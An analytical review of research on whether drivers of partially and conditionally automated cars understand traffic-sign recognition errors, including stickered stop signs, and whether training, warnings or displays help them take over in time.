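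An alert is the hardest of these requests to meet, because a car that misreads the lane lines with high confidence detects no error to report. Showing each recognised stop sign on the dashboard avoids this problem, because a driver who sees a stop sign on the road but not on the display has reason to think the car missed it. One participant wanted such a message "so that humans know that the AI knows there is a stop sign". The message would have to appear early enough to leave the driver time to brake, and the driver would have to notice when it didn't appear.

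### Seeing the stickers and stopping the car

Zhang and colleagues recommended a driving simulator as the next step because their participants only watched. Their laboratory has since used one to test explanations for drivers (Li, Gao and colleagues, *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*). Aliebrahimi had already put 20 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car, told them to monitor the road and take over if needed, and had the car ignore a stop sign with stickers on it (*Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, 2022).

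After the drive, they chose from a list what unusual thing they had noticed in the last minute:

| Answer | Stopped the car | Did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| "Physical change of stop sign" | 7 | 8 |
| Any other answer | 3 | 2 |

Fifteen of 20 is a much higher share than three of 57, but the list made the question much easier. The other options were a traffic light that was off, an animal at the roadside and "not sure", so someone who remembered only that the car had ignored a stop sign could guess the answer. Each driver also made four drives in random order, with a different fault and a similar question each time, so most would have been looking out for something odd by the time they reached the stop sign. Aliebrahimi probably overstates how many drivers would notice stickers unprompted. Zhang and colleagues probably understate it, because the sign in their video was small.

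Eight drivers reported the change to the sign and still didn't stop. Three others stopped without reporting it, presumably because they saw that the car wasn't going to stop. The bottom row of the table has only five people, too few to tell whether noticing the stickers made drivers more likely to stop.

In another of the four drives, the traffic lights at a junction switched between red and green every two seconds. Nineteen drivers noticed, and 13 of them stopped. Aliebrahimi suggests that people know from experience what can happen at a junction with faulty lights, which fits the idea that drivers rely on familiar causes. But other vehicles were also in that junction, while nobody was crossing at the stop sign, so the drivers had a good reason to stop at the lights, whatever they thought was wrong with them.

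## What drivers know from ordinary use

Few drivers will ever pass a stop sign altered to fool software, but wrong speed limits on the dashboard are far more common. In a Thatcham test reported by Auto Express, one car got about a quarter of speed-limit changes wrong. A driver who knows the real limit can compare it with the one displayed and learn something about the car's sign recognition without any technical knowledge. Surveys since 2023 give some idea of what owners have learned this way, although they covered switching features off much more than misread signs.

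### Who switches speed assistance off

Deltapoll surveyed 1,561 UK car owners for the consumer organisation Which? in January 2025, with answers weighted to represent the adult population. Among people whose cars had speed assistance, 46% turned it off at least some of the time. This was the highest figure among the five features in the survey, ahead of lane-keeping (42%) and emergency braking (34%).

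The 46% figure is a poor guide to how many drivers have seen the function make mistakes, because most people who had turned it off said they felt they didn't need it. A driver doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone, for example, may silence the alert because the car has read the sign correctly.

Which? also heard from owners whose cars plainly misread signs. One woman said that her Hyundai constantly got limits wrong and had once shown 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Passingham's magazine article on the same survey, *Is technology ruining new cars?*, describes cars that read an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50, or a "3 t" weight limit as 30. A brand that was new to Britain had not set up its car to recognise the national speed limit sign at all. Hundreds of people wrote to Which? about their cars' behaviour, many of them after it had asked for experiences with one model's lane-keeping. People with a grievance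 are the most likely to answer such a request, so their accounts are evidence of what goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

A second British survey, *Vehicle safety technology*, comes from Brake, a road safety charity that campaigns to make these features compulsory. Brake's partner, Seeing Machines, supplies driver-monitoring technology and would gain from such a law. The market research company SurveyGoo questioned 2,016 drivers for Brake in March 2025, and 35% named at least one safety feature they had switched off, compared with 54% in the Which? survey. Part of the gap arises because 19% of the drivers in Brake's survey had cars with none of the features. Excluding them raises the 35% to about 43%.

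Of the drivers who had turned off speed assistance, 44% told Brake that they found it annoying and 31% that they didn't think it would make them safer. Those who found it annoying may have meant that it beeped at the wrong limit or that it beeped too often at the right one. Some drivers also said they had switched off systems that Brake points out can't be switched off. Eight per cent said this of the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights when they brake hard, and 2% said it of the event data recorder.

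Neither Which? nor Brake says how many drivers have seen their car misread a sign, or how often. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports Thatcham's view that repeated errors may lower confidence and lead some drivers to switch the function off. That is plausible, but it is only an expectation. The reasons drivers gave in the two surveys don't distinguish wrong warnings from unwanted ones.

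American research has mostly had to ask people about speed assistance before they have tried it. *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows*, from IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute, reports that 64% of people asked about a version that only warns the driver found it acceptable. The figure was 50% for a version that pushes back through the accelerator and 52% for one that restricts acceleration. As far as the respondents knew, the product they were judging reads every sign.

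### Half of owners know that their car reads signs

The most detailed evidence on knowledge comes from the Netherlands, where the government's road agency, Rijkswaterstaat, surveys car owners every year and compares their answers with records of what each car contains. *Monitor Smart Mobility 2026* (2026) gives the results for new cars in 2025:

| Feature | New cars that had it | Owners with it who knew | Owners without it who knew |
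|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition | 64% | 51% | 77% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 61% | 89% | 67% |
| Lane-keeping assistance | 75% | 81% | 73% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 95% | 58% | 68% |

About half the owners whose new car could read signs didn't know it, and nearly a quarter of those whose car apparently lacked the feature thought they had it. The share who knew their car could read signs had hardly changed since 2023, when *Monitor Smart Mobility 2024* (2024) put it at 50%. Awareness of emergency braking is also low, perhaps because most drivers never see it work, but sign recognition shows a picture on the dashboard several times in an ordinary journey.

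The features' names may explain some of this. The Dutch survey listed traffic sign recognition, speed limit recognition and speed assistance separately, so a driver who sees a "50" light up every morning might reasonably tick one of the last two instead of the first. Carmakers' names also vary. Brake notes that Renault sells its speed assistance as "Traffic Sign Recognition with Speed Limiter", while Mercedes calls its version "Speed Limit Pilot". The 51% therefore probably understates how many people have noticed that their car shows them signs. The records also miss some optional equipment, so a few of the owners who reported a feature their car seemed to lack will have been right.

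### What they know about its limits

Drivers who know that their car reads signs may not know when it will fail to. Rijkswaterstaat's *Onderzoek rijtaakondersteunende systemen (ADAS) 2023* (2023) also tried to measure that second kind of knowledge. The consultancy MuConsult surveyed 2,892 owners of cars built from 2017 to 2023, most from an online panel and the rest from an association of business drivers. The survey contained 149 statements about driver assistance. Each owner responded on a five-point scale to the statements about features in their own car. The researchers had decided in advance which answers showed the right knowledge or behaviour.

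On average, 47% of owners gave a suitable answer. The lowest score was 35%, for speed assistance that warns the driver, while ordinary cruise control scored 70%. The 35% comes from the survey report itself, but *Monitor Smart Mobility 2024* gives 45% for speed assistance from the same year's research. A minister's letter to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer) in its 2024–2025 session again described knowledge of this feature as the weakest, although it was by then compulsory in new cars.

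Owners did better on statements about what they do with a feature (57%) than on statements about how it works (40%). On the second kind of statement, a relatively large share of owners didn't know whether a feature performs the same in all weather or on all types of road, or wrongly said that it did. An owner who believes that it does has no reason to check the dashboard more carefully in snow than in sunshine. Participants in Kelly and colleagues' study made a similar assumption about an AI that answered trivia questions.

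With a score of 35%, the other 65% includes neutral answers and "don't know", which a driver who has never used the feature in fog might choose. It therefore isn't the share of owners who trust speed assistance too much. The score also averages over statements on different matters, so it can't show how many people know that a camera may pick up the sign for a side road.

In 2025 the average across all features was back at 47%, down from 51% in 2024. The researchers had dropped two statements and made some others more precise, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign that knowledge improved as more cars came with these functions. One reassuring result in *Monitor Smart Mobility 2026* is that drivers largely continued to rely on what they could see and did not blindly trust the car's signals.

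The same monitor reports that drivers used speed assistance clearly less in 2025 than in 2024. They also switched off the compulsory warning version more often than the average feature, and the monitor suggests that they may find it intrusive. Part of the change is probably due to differences in the cars' systems, because surveys from before the warning version became compulsory covered several other kinds of speed assistance. More owners were satisfied with speed assistance as a whole in 2025, but more were also dissatisfied, and fewer were neutral.

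### Owners who let the car steer

The best-known figures on Level 2 are old. In 2018 the American motoring organisation AAA reported that about four in ten Americans expected a partially automated system with a name like "Autopilot" to drive the car by itself. Frotcom's *Die Einschränkungen der Fahrerassistenzsysteme sind vielen Fahrern nicht bekannt* (2019) summarises a University of Iowa survey, conducted for AAA, of people who owned recent cars with driver assistance. Eighty per cent of them thought their lane-change assistant could do things such as watch the road behind the car or detect cyclists and fast-passing vehicles.

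In the Dutch survey of 2023, nearly 400 owners said their car had both adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which steers it along the middle of the lane. A car doing both at once is in effect at Level 2. More than 80% of these owners used the two together at least occasionally. Most said they did so to drive in a more relaxed way (67%) or more safely (51%), but 13% said they then had to pay less attention themselves, and 2% said they could do something else, such as look at a phone.

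The 13%, perhaps 40 people, either misunderstood their duty to supervise the car or were willing to neglect it, though some may only have meant that driving felt less tiring. Comparing this figure with AAA's four in ten doesn't show progress, because AAA asked the public what a name suggested, while these owners were explaining their own habits. Neither question was about signs, and an owner may know that they must watch the road but not know whether the car will stop at a stop sign.

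### What people say they want to know

Carlton and Eshete's survey, in which 64.2% of respondents wanted to understand all the risks of sign recognition, is weak evidence that owners want to know more than they do. They recruited the 159 respondents through LinkedIn, Facebook and direct contact, so the sample included their own acquaintances and probably people more interested in technology than most. They also asked what would "enhance your comfort level" with fully autonomous sign recognition and offered product specifications, test data, risks, training and "other", so almost anyone who ticked a box was bound to ask for information.

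The 38 answers under "other" are more revealing because people had to think of them unaided. The most common request, made by 5% of the sample (about eight people), was for strong cyber security. Another 3.7% said they would never trust autonomous vehicles. So a few people were thinking about deliberate interference, but far fewer than one might guess from the 64.2%.

Dutch owners gave almost the opposite impression. In the 2023 survey, 66% said they needed no further information about how the features in their own car worked. They were answering about a car they already drove rather than one they might have to trust in future, and an owner who has had no trouble for two years may think there is nothing left to learn.

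*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) reports a study of 17 licensed drivers, run in autumn 2022. Each driver watched six 30-second videos from behind a windscreen, two with a crash and two with a near-crash. The researchers told the drivers that they were passengers in a fully autonomous vehicle and could not take over. After each video, the drivers could type their own questions to "the car", and a member of the team secretly typed the replies.

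Participants asked more than 300 questions, many of them to work out what state the car was in and why it had behaved as it did. They also disputed its decisions, particularly after a crash or near-crash, and asked what such cars can do and how they work in general. People evidently become curious when they see something go wrong, and owners whose cars run without visible problems may never have that experience.

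The footage, however, came from an American study of ordinary driving, so human drivers made the mistakes. In one crash, the driver ran over a kerb while rummaging in the glove compartment. We can learn from the questions what people want to know about a car they believe is automated, but not whether they could anticipate a real system's errors.

Before the question stage, participants also marked statements about each video as true or false. Molaei and colleagues took the facts from experts' notes on the footage, which record things like stop signs and stop sign violations. Such an item tests whether a viewer noticed the sign or violation, not whether they could have predicted it. The researchers used the quiz only to check that people were paying attention.

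In a second study with 83 participants, people who read a written explanation of the car's decisions and could then ask follow-up questions understood those decisions better than people who only watched the videos. They also understood them better than people who could ask questions but got no explanation first. People seem to need some idea of what the car was doing before they know what to ask.

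### What a wrong number on the dashboard teaches

Drivers learn some of these systems' weaknesses through experience. In *Monitor Smart Mobility 2026*, Dutch lorry drivers, who spend far longer with these systems than most people, said that lane assistance copes badly with roadworks and narrow lanes, and sometimes mistakes old markings or lines of tar for the edge of the lane. Some had seen collision warnings go off at road signs, shadows or branches. Passingham, who had driven 11 cars in three months, wrote that he soon got used to each car's quirks and learned where to pay extra attention. Neither he nor the lorry drivers were tested on whether they could predict the next error, but expecting trouble at tar lines prepares a driver much better than merely finding the system irritating.

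These errors are easy to learn from because they happen often, the driver can see them, and the cause is usually still there the next day. If a car picks up the 30 sign on a side road every morning, its owner will know about that junction within a week. They may not guess that other junctions could have the same effect, and they are even less likely to guess that a sticker on a sign could.

Drivers are also more likely to notice when speed assistance reads a limit too low than when it reads one too high. If a driver is doing 30 mph in a 30 zone and the car reads the limit as 20, it beeps and the driver notices the error, but if it reads the limit as 40, there is no alert. A driver who relies on the display because they missed the sign is the least likely to discover that it was wrong. After a year, such a driver may sincerely report that the car is always too cautious, having never noticed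 it showing too high a limit.

Drivers have little chance to learn about rare failures from experience. If a car misses one stop sign in 2,000 and its owner passes 1,000 of them in a year, the probability that the car misses none is about 61%, so most such owners would see no failures that year. Many would not notice a miss if it happened, because an attentive driver who starts braking early, as a Level 2 driver might well do, never finds out whether the car would have stopped.

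It is also unclear what drivers conclude about stop signs from a run of wrong speed limits. They might come to doubt everything the camera reads, which would happen to leave them better prepared for a missed stop sign. Or they might decide that the car misreads speed limits but reads other signs well. Lee and See's distinction between general and specific trust allows for both. None of the surveys of owners set out to measure how often drivers notice misread signs, whether they can predict the next one, or whether such errors change what they expect at an altered sign. Researchers could cheaply test whether drivers can predict misreadings by asking owners what their dashboard will show at each of 20 signs on an unfamiliar route and then filming the drive.

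## Whether better knowledge would lead to a better takeover

An owner who correctly predicted the dashboard reading at all 20 signs would know the car's sign recognition very well, but might not drive any more safely. Garcia and colleagues assumed that drivers who can foresee a failure are better placed to take over. Spelled out, that argument has four premises:

1. The car misreads a sign and gives no alert.
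2. The driver doesn't expect this.
3. A driver who did expect it would watch the road and act in time.
4. If the driver did nothing, the missed sign would cause harm.

Surveys support the second premise, because most respondents expected software to recognise altered signs that they could read themselves. The other three premises depend on how cars and drivers behave on the road, which a questionnaire can't show.

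### Failures that the car doesn't announce

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses "silent failure" for any automation failure that happens without an explicit alert to the driver. The car may have malfunctioned, reached a limit it doesn't detect, or misclassified something on the road. One of the paper's examples is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to identify a truck.

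Cars also usually give no warning when they misread a sign. Thatcham's road tests suggest that cars misread speed-limit signs every day. There is much less evidence that they misread stop signs, and only one of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested missed any altered ones.

Mole and colleagues studied how people cope with silent failures they are expecting. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds used a driving simulator to supervise a car that steered itself round a bend at about 18 mph. In each 15-second trial, the researchers added an error to the steering, so the car drifted towards the edge of the road, sometimes quickly and sometimes almost imperceptibly. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Each participant did 192 trials, half of them while also listening for particular letters in a stream of speech.

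The faster the car was drifting, the sooner they responded. These averages for undistracted drivers follow from the line that Mole and colleagues fitted to the data:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Average response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |

The car left the road in only 0.25% of trials. Listening for letters cost drivers about 0.1 seconds of the time left at takeover.

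These participants were about as ready for a failure as anyone could be, because they had already experienced dozens, the road was empty, and they had little else to look at. Mole and colleagues therefore describe their predictions for real roads as a best case. They also calculated that if drivers took one second longer to respond, a car that stopped steering and went straight on would leave its lane in more than 75% of cases. This calculation was for typical British bends, at 60 mph on a rural road or 70 mph on a motorway.

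That extra second comes from a meta-analysis of requested takeovers, in which drivers facing an unpredictable request were about a second slower than drivers who had been through one before. It is a rough estimate of how much faster drivers respond when they expect a takeover. However, the faster drivers had practised a takeover, not just read that one might be necessary.

### Approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h

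A car that misses a stop sign carries on at the same speed, so its motion doesn't alert the driver to the failure the way drifting in a bend does.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. According to Mole and colleagues, drivers in laboratory studies respond to a silent steering failure in about one to two seconds when the need to act is obvious and urgent. A driver who takes two seconds travels 28 metres before responding. If surprise adds the extra second from the meta-analysis, the distance is 42 metres.

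Drivers can usually read a stop sign from further away than that. If nothing blocks the view, someone whose eyesight is half as sharp as 20/20 can read letters 20 cm tall from about 70 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in another 14 metres. So even a driver who took three seconds to start braking would stop with 14 metres to spare, if they began to respond as soon as they could read the sign.

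A driver who expects the car to stop has no reason to respond that early. If the car normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it starts braking about 32 metres before the line, and until then nothing looks wrong. The next table shows what happens if the driver waits until that point, sees that the car isn't slowing down, and then brakes hard:

| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Where the car stops |
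|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14 m | 4 m before the line |
| 2 seconds | 28 m | 9 m past the line |
| 3 seconds | 42 m | 23 m past the line |

A driver who suspects that the car may miss a sign can brake at once, or wait with a foot over the brake pedal and probably respond in about a second. Both work without any knowledge of classifiers. Someone who keeps a foot over the brake at every junction out of habit gets the same benefit.

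Responding late is less dangerous when the system misreads a speed limit. If cruise control reads a 50 sign as 80 and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, a driver who takes three seconds to respond is going about 11 km/h too fast, but isn't in the middle of a junction.

Expecting the car to act may also slow the driver's response. Mole and colleagues describe attempts to model how drivers brake when adaptive cruise control fails silently. In these models, the driver accumulates evidence of danger as the vehicle ahead looms larger, and brakes once there is enough. Drivers supervising automation brake later than drivers in manual control. In one version of the model, this is because they disregard looming they expected to see, assuming that the car will deal with it. A version in which the evidence builds up more slowly also reproduces the delay, so these models can't show whether expectation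 is the cause.

The delay seen with cruise control also occurs with Level 2 systems. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers in a simulator began to avoid hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when a Level 2 system was driving.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it

The third premise assumes that a driver who knows the car's limits and is watching the road will act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) gives good reason to doubt this. Its 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees who didn't work on automated driving. On a test track, they supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front steered round a dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

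There were three experiments, and participants in the later ones received more information and more reminders:

| Drivers | What they learned beforehand | Reminders while driving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A short instruction to supervise the car | None | The car braked by itself; six drivers steered away |
| 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | Five hit the bag |
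| 60 | Classroom training, which said that the car would not react to some obstacles | To look at the road and, for half of them, to hold the wheel | Sixteen hit the obstacle |

In the second and third experiments, where the car did not brake for the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at it. The crash rate was 31% with the manual and 27% with the classroom training. That difference is far too small to show that the training helped, and the two experiments used different obstacles.

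All five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. None of them had their hands on the wheel, whereas all 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of it. Keeping hands on the wheel isn't always enough, though, because some drivers in the third experiment did so and still crashed. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, also reports that about a third of drivers crashed in a similar event, whether or not they had to hold the wheel. Her experiment is so similar to the Volvo ones that they may share participants, which means it can't be treated as independent confirmation.

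Most of the drivers who hit the rubbish bag in the second experiment said they had trusted the car. One was about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who avoided the bag. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they did.

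The setting may have made drivers more passive than they would be on a public road. Some said that this was a controlled test in which a collision would probably do no harm, and two of the five had chosen not to intervene. They might have acted differently if the obstacle had been a lorry.

Even so, the third premise treats what drivers know and what they expect at a given moment as the same thing, and the experiments separate them. Drivers' expectations at that moment seem to have mattered a great deal, much more than what they had read or heard beforehand, perhaps because half an hour of competent driving by the car had persuaded them that it could cope. A driver could pass a written test on the limits of sign recognition and still expect the car to stop at this junction.

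### One car described in two ways

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested more directly whether expectations change behaviour. They modified a 2015 Infiniti Q50 so they could set its steering function to high or low capability. They trained 96 drivers to expect either high or low capability, regardless of the actual setting. Some drivers therefore had accurate expectations, while others expected too much or too little of the car.

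The drivers used the car on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes had to send text messages or watch a video. On the seventh of 12 trials, either the car steered towards the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one. Training made no significant difference to how long drivers took to resolve the situation.

Expectations may still matter. The test statistic for training (χ = 2.8) corresponds to a p-value of about .09 if it is an ordinary chi-squared value, so training may have made a difference that a study of 96 drivers was too small to confirm. The measure was also a poor indicator of drivers' reactions. Russell and colleagues counted the event with the slow vehicle as over when the driver released the brake or when adaptive cruise control had matched the slower speed, so the event could end without the driver doing anything. Thirteen of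 the drivers had not reacted when the experimenter intervened after six seconds.

Training did affect how ready the drivers were. Those who expected a more capable car had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel for most of the period just before the surprise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 9.4, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. On the test track, when the car really was capable, drivers trained to expect this also spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time looking away from the road. On public roads, training had no significant effect on where drivers looked.

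Several drivers, from every group, saw the slow vehicle but did not brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do". They were attentive, and adaptive cruise control did slow the car. If the car had missed a stop sign, a driver who waited for the same reason would use up the 32 metres in the example above.

An older simulator experiment by Bliss and Acton, summarised by Russell and colleagues, somewhat supports the idea that expecting errors makes people check for themselves. Bliss and Acton told drivers how reliable a collision alarm was. When only half of the alarms were genuine, drivers ignored more of them, but they also checked their mirrors more deliberately and had fewer collisions than drivers whose alarms were always right. However, the drivers with the unreliable alarm kept hearing false alarms, so they learned from experience as well as from what they had been told. They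 also had an alarm to respond to, whereas a driver whose car misses a sign gets no alert.

### Does it help to know about cyberattacks?

The third premise could also be true of more specific knowledge of how attackers fool software, which might help drivers take over faster when it happens. Aliebrahimi surveyed the 20 drivers in the simulator study about cybersecurity after their four drives, and concluded that more knowledge can raise drivers' awareness of the situation and so help them control the car.

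The study tested only the first half of that claim. Aliebrahimi compared people's survey answers with an awareness score, which was how many of four questions about each drive they answered correctly. The study did not compare cybersecurity knowledge with whether people stopped the car.

The link with awareness is weak as well. Only one of the four awareness questions was about the attack, and the others covered things like the colour of the vehicle behind or the position of a parked one. Seven of the 28 comparisons between survey answers and awareness scores were clearly significant, which is more than the one or two that chance would usually produce. But the thesis reports one of the seven as F(4, 11) = 1.2, p = .01, and an F that small should give a p-value of about .36. The survey also counted feeling protected against identity theft as cybersecurity awareness, though a careless person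 may feel protected too.

If awareness led to takeovers, drivers should at least have stopped more often in the drives where their awareness was higher. They didn't:

| Attack | Average awareness score, 0 to 4 | Noticed the attack | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light on the windscreen | 2.55 | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Instrument panel going dark | 2.05 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights changing every two seconds | 1.70 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
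| Altered stop sign | 1.60 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Aliebrahimi counted a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks. That is debatable for the attack on the instrument panel, because a driver who can still see the road may reasonably carry on and look for a place to pull over. Carrying on is harder to justify in the bright-light attack, which repeatedly blocked the view ahead. Seven people who had noticed the light let the car drive on.

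Drivers seem to have stopped when they saw a danger, but noticing a fault was not enough to make them stop. So at a stop sign, knowing that the car may drive straight through the junction should help more than knowing what "spoofing" means.

### Is the knowledge redundant at Level 2 and useless at Level 3?

A Level 2 driver has to watch for signs whatever the car can do. A driver who is watching will see the stop sign and can brake without ever having heard of adversarial images, and knowing about them won't help a driver who isn't watching to see the sign. At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to watch at all, and a silent failure produces no request to take over. Someone answering email in the driver's seat won't see the junction or the stickers on the sign. On this view, teaching drivers about sign recognition is pointless at either level.

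Level 2 drivers fall further short of their duty to supervise the car than the objection implies. In the first Volvo experiment, all 30 drivers had instructions to supervise the car, yet 11 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The drivers whom Russell and colleagues trained to expect more of the car were more willing to take their hands off the wheel. People evidently adjust their supervision to what they think the car can do.

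The objection also assumes that a driver who is watching will brake. More than a quarter of the drivers in the later Volvo experiments watched the obstacle and still hit it, many of them because they thought the car would act. A Level 2 driver watching a stop sign may make the same mistake, and expecting less of the car could prevent it.

The objection is much stronger at Level 3. Knowledge might still help drivers understand a takeover request faster, for example if they already know that roadworks confuse the car. But drivers seem to manage well without it when the request comes early enough. In Pipkorn's second experiment, drivers used a car that needed no supervision and asked them to take over shortly before an obstacle came into view. All of them took over and none hit the obstacle. They did about as well after up to 15 minutes of automation as they had after driving manually.

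Russell and colleagues cite a simulator study by Banks and Stanton in which nearly a quarter of drivers failed to regain control when asked to. The display had left drivers unsure whether they or the car had control, and knowing more about road signs would not have resolved that confusion.

None of this helps a Level 3 driver whose car misreads a sign without detecting the error. The car has to prevent such errors or detect them.

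### When a missed sign does harm

Most missed stop signs probably don't lead to a collision, because another road user has to be in the way. Suppose a crash is possible only if a crossing vehicle reaches the junction during a particular three-second window, and that vehicles arrive at random. The chance of that is about 5% if 60 vehicles an hour use the other road, and about 39% if 600 do. Drivers on that road may brake in time, but they have priority and don't expect to need to.

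The car's other sensors provide some protection. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) describes how automated vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Radar can't read "STOP", but it can detect a van crossing ahead, and the car may then brake. The car may brake too late if a hedge or a parked lorry hides the van until the last moment. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* lists pedestrians, animals and oncoming vehicles among what driver assistance may fail to detect. In many cases, a missed sign does harm only if the car or another driver also fails to react to the danger itself.

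Aliebrahimi attributes nine simulated crashes to drivers who didn't react to an attack. The simulation placed a road worker in front of the car when there was a bright light on its windscreen, but had nobody crossing at the altered stop sign. The amount of simulated harm in such an experiment depends largely on what the researchers put in the road.

Deliberate attacks on signs are also harder to carry out than many research papers imply. Marchiori and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks on automated vehicles, half of them on road signs. Many of the attacks require access to the internal parameters of the car's software, its outputs or the car's camera images, and a real attacker would rarely have any of these. Putting a patch on a sign is more realistic, but the attacker has to know which road the target will take and place the patch carefully, and the weather or light may still stop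 it from working.

That account convincingly explains why it is difficult to attack one particular car. It applies less to a vandal who doesn't care which car misses the sign, since thousands of cars a day may pass a sticker at a busy junction. The vandal still needs an alteration that works on those cars, and the low success rate that Wang and colleagues found suggests that this is difficult too. Marchiori and colleagues made an argument about feasibility and did not count incidents, so their paper can't show how often people attempt such attacks.

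They also suggest that a Level 3 car could detect an attack and ask the driver to take over, but this would not help with silent failures.

Ordinary errors are a better reason to worry about harm than deliberate attacks, because they need no attacker and can affect every vulnerable car that passes the sign, day after day. Most of the resulting speed errors will be harmless, but harsh braking on a motorway could cause a collision even if the driver corrects it within two seconds.

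### How much of the argument holds

The first premise holds for speed limits and, on present evidence, for stop signs in some cars. The second holds for most of the people researchers have asked. The fourth holds for a minority of missed signs, more often at busy junctions than at quiet ones.

The third premise, that better knowledge would lead to a better takeover, is the weakest. Drivers who expect a failure at a particular moment do respond quickly, and lower expectations probably make Level 2 drivers supervise more carefully. But drivers who have only learned about a system's limits may still wait for the car to act, and at Level 3 the premise does not hold unless the car gives an alert.

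Suppose, using invented numbers, that Level 2 cars miss 100 stop signs and 70 of the drivers aren't expecting it. Better knowledge gets 20 of those 70 to brake in time when they otherwise wouldn't have. If the chance of a crossing vehicle being in the way is 5%, this prevents one collision. At the busier junction, where the chance is 39%, it prevents about eight. The result depends heavily on the figure of 20, which none of these experiments measured. They either used obstacles and steering errors instead of signs or didn't compare drivers' knowledge with their takeovers.

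## Whether training, warnings or explanations help

In the last of the Volvo experiments, drivers learned in a classroom that the car would not react to some obstacles, but more than a quarter still hit one. Researchers have since tried teaching drivers something other than a list of limits, warning them when something goes wrong, and showing them what the car has recognised.

Drivers may have to remember their training for months or years before they need it. A warning requires no memory, but the driver has only a few seconds to act on it, and the car must first detect its own mistake. A display of what the car has recognised works even when the car detects no mistake, but the driver has to keep comparing it with the signs on the road.

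### Forty-one limits or two crashes

DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared two training videos about two advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Each video lasted about eight minutes. The first showed pictures of 41 situations in which one of the systems may not work. The second covered only two situations and concentrated on the driver's responsibility to watch the road. In one of these situations, a slower car cuts in while the driver is looking at a phone, and the cars collide. The video then replays the scene with a driver who is watching the road and brakes in time.

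The 61 participants watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it, and again at least four weeks later. For each clip, they said what they would do if they were using both functions. The functions could handle half of the clips, and the rest required the driver to step in.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told the two kinds of clip apart. People who had never used the functions improved after the training, whichever video they saw, and the improvement lasted until the follow-up. Straight after training, those who had seen the long list were more inclined to take over, whether or not the clip called for it, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The group that saw the long list also had lower trust in the car in clips it could handle.

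If the video covering 41 limits had prepared drivers much better than the one covering two, the study should have shown some sign of it. But a study of 61 people could easily miss a modest difference between the videos. There was also no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same clips again.

The interviews suggest why a long list might not help. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reports that 15 of the 32 people who saw the list complained that there were too many limitations. Two people who had never used the functions said they wouldn't use them. Two others now felt more comfortable doing something else at the wheel in situations that weren't on the list, which one compared to having a "green light".

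### What to teach about signs

Neither video covered sign recognition, but a list of what makes it fail would also be long, including snow, low sun, stickers on lorries and out-of-date maps. The list would vary from car to car and might change with a software update.

Drivers would also forget much of what they learned. DeGuzman cites earlier research in which drivers forgot limits they did not experience. Of the 25 people in her study who used the functions between the two sessions, only three reported encountering a limit. Missed stop signs are probably rarer still, so a driver who learned about them might go a year without a reminder.

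A more serious problem is that a driver who has learned that recognition fails on dirty signs and in fog may treat a clear day as a "green light" to stop checking the display, even though the camera can still pick up a clean 30 sign on a side road. Telling drivers to read every sign themselves, and to be ready to brake at every stop sign, also covers failures that nobody thought to list.

DeGuzman's next experiment gives this approach some support. Forty drivers used a simulated car with both functions and a monitor that alerted them when they looked away from the road for about three seconds. Some had seen a video about limits, some one about responsibility, and the rest had no training. Before any hazard developed, the responsibility group made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than the untrained group. They also took over sooner than both other groups. The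 video about limits had no detectable benefit over no training. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the published version, also reports this result.

Still, the responsibility group was no more likely to take over, and its closest gaps to other vehicles were no larger. Each group had only 13 or 14 people, and they drove soon after the training. The responsibility video acted out two crashes, while the other video showed a series of pictures, so the crashes may have affected people more than the message did.

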